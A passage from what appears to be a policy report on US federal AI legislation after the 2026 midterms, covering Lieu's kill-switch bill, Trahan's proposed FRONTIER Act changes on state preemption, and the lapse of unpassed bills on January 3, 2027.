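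Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes, and take control in January. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18. He wants Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before the session ends, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He accepts that federal rules could override weaker state laws but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

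Trahan has moved in the same direction. On November 19 she published a summary of proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act. They would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. If the final text matched the summary, a state could again require reports on small, capable models. By late November she had not released revised bill text.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed Moran's bill on the first day of the new session, Commerce would have until early July to set the thresholds.
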